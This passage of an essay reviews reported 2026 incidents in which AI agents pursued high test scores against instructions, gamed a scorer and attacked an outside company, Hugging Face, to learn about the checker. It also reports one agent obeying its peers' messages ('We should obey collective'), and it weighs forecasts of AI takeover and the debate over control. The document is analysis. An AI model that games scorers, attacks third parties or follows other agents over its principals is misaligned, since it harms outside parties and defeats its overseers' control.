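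If a model persistently seeks high scores across tasks and against instructions, getting high scores is in one sense its own goal, since nobody asked for it. But the goal is narrow, because it depends on a scorer and may leave the model with nothing to pursue once the test is over. Theories of takeover require goals that give a system reasons to gain and keep power. A model can take harmful steps toward an assigned task without having such goals, just as an employee can commit fraud to meet a sales target without having a secret plan for the company.

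The agents that accepted individual failure complicate this reading. An agent pursuing only its own passing score had no reason to give it up so that others could learn something. The sacrifice slightly resembles concern for consequences beyond the training episode, which Carlsmith treated as a precondition for scheming. There is a simpler explanation for at least one agent, which may have treated its peers' messages as instructions. Mother Jones quotes its reasoning as "We should obey collective". The agent then tried to delay, but the others apparently persuaded it.

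To separate these explanations, researchers could tell an agent that the score does not matter, remove the scorer, or replace the assignment halfway through. An agent that had only taken its assignment too far should stop, while one with a lasting aim should look for other ways to serve it. After the July attack, METR called on companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. According to The Decoder, METR wanted to know which "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Without that information, the evidence for and against lasting aims in models remains weak.

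### The positions of late 2026

The people most alarmed in late 2026 based their case mainly on the speed of AI progress rather than on proof that current models have goals of their own. After METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had become faster, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project and led the work on *AI 2027*, wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would apparently come in 2027 after all.

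According to a summary of the project's reasons by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, the speedup from AI is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario if METR is right. Kokotajlo had given roughly a 4% chance to acceleration like that seen in recent trends. The project's forecasters now expect a system that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his median date for the automated researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The project expects the AI systems that such a researcher builds to become increasingly misaligned over successive generations, so its fear does not depend on today's models already having dangerous goals.

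In 2023, Paul Christiano argued against Soares that a system could be very good at planning without wanting anything. By November 2026 he was on OpenAI's board and, speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. This is compatible with his earlier argument, because the possibility of building capable systems that don't want anything doesn't guarantee that developers will build them that way.

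Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's report on the July attack, puts more weight on the incident itself. She wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the incidents of six months earlier. She expected capabilities to keep advancing extremely fast and was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late. In November she added that AI systems that had been through a feedback loop of self-improvement could easily overpower humanity in a conflict.

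In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor described AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and rejected the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future. They expected its economic and social effects to take decades. In their response to the 2026 incidents, they agreed with security practitioners that OpenAI had protected its systems inadequately, and said that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

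They also made a concession to the other side by calling the control of AI agents an unsolved problem. In 2025 they had written that keeping control would require no technical breakthroughs. Now they said it would need new research as capabilities grew, usable tools, and changes in how companies are run. They wanted companies to be liable for what their agents do and were cautiously optimistic that control could keep up. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk from July, Narayanan said their framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

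The two sides differ mainly on that exception. If AI research speeds itself up dramatically, Narayanan's own condition fails and control methods may have too little time to mature. Otherwise, companies can learn from accidents as other industries have. The evidence for such a speed-up was mixed. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one for Anthropic. Sceptics add that past gains depended on huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. Mowshowitz thought it clearly a mistake to dismiss superintelligence in 2027, but he put the chance of an automated AI researcher that year somewhat below 50% and worried that others were treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

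### How the predictions of 2023 and 2024 fared

Turner's 2024 prediction that training for agency might well produce agency has held up best. The agents of 2026 are persistent largely because their training rewarded whole attempts at a task. His more reassuring claim, that larger models with only light tuning would not scheme, has not been contradicted, but the leading models are no longer only lightly tuned. The researchers at ARC Evals were also right that further training could make models much more competent as agents.

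Soares's first claim, that success at long tasks would come with behaviour that looks like wanting, fits the evidence fairly well. When the July agents met an obstacle, they looked for ways around it and returned to the same target, which is close to his definition of such behaviour. The tendency to seek high scores partly supports his second claim, that powerful systems would pursue ends their developers had not chosen. His prediction that such systems will resist people who try to stop them is still open, since he expected this mainly from systems much smarter than today's.

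Belrose and Pope anticipated part of what happened. Agents that game a scorer behave much like the planning system in their hospital example, which exploits mistakes in the program that checks its plans. But agents also attacked an outside company to learn more about the checker, which the example did not include, so exploiting a flawed test turned out to be more harmful than it sounded. Their 0.1% estimate for spontaneous scheming remains untested.

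LeCun predicted that errors would accumulate until long outputs became hopeless, but this has not been a practical limit on checkable work, at least at moderate success rates. Sohl-Dickstein expected in 2023 that we would see accidents rather than a single misaligned power, and the evidence is mixed. The attackers were messy and repetitive, as he would have predicted, but hundreds of them worked toward the same unwanted goal.

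Narayanan and Kapoor's record is also mixed. A June 2024 essay, which they list in *The newsletter at a glance*, argued that scaling would run out and that the only question was when. This prediction has no date, so events cannot refute it, but capabilities grew faster over the following two years, partly because developers found new kinds of training. Their August 2026 claim that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research has better support, though it rests on two case studies.
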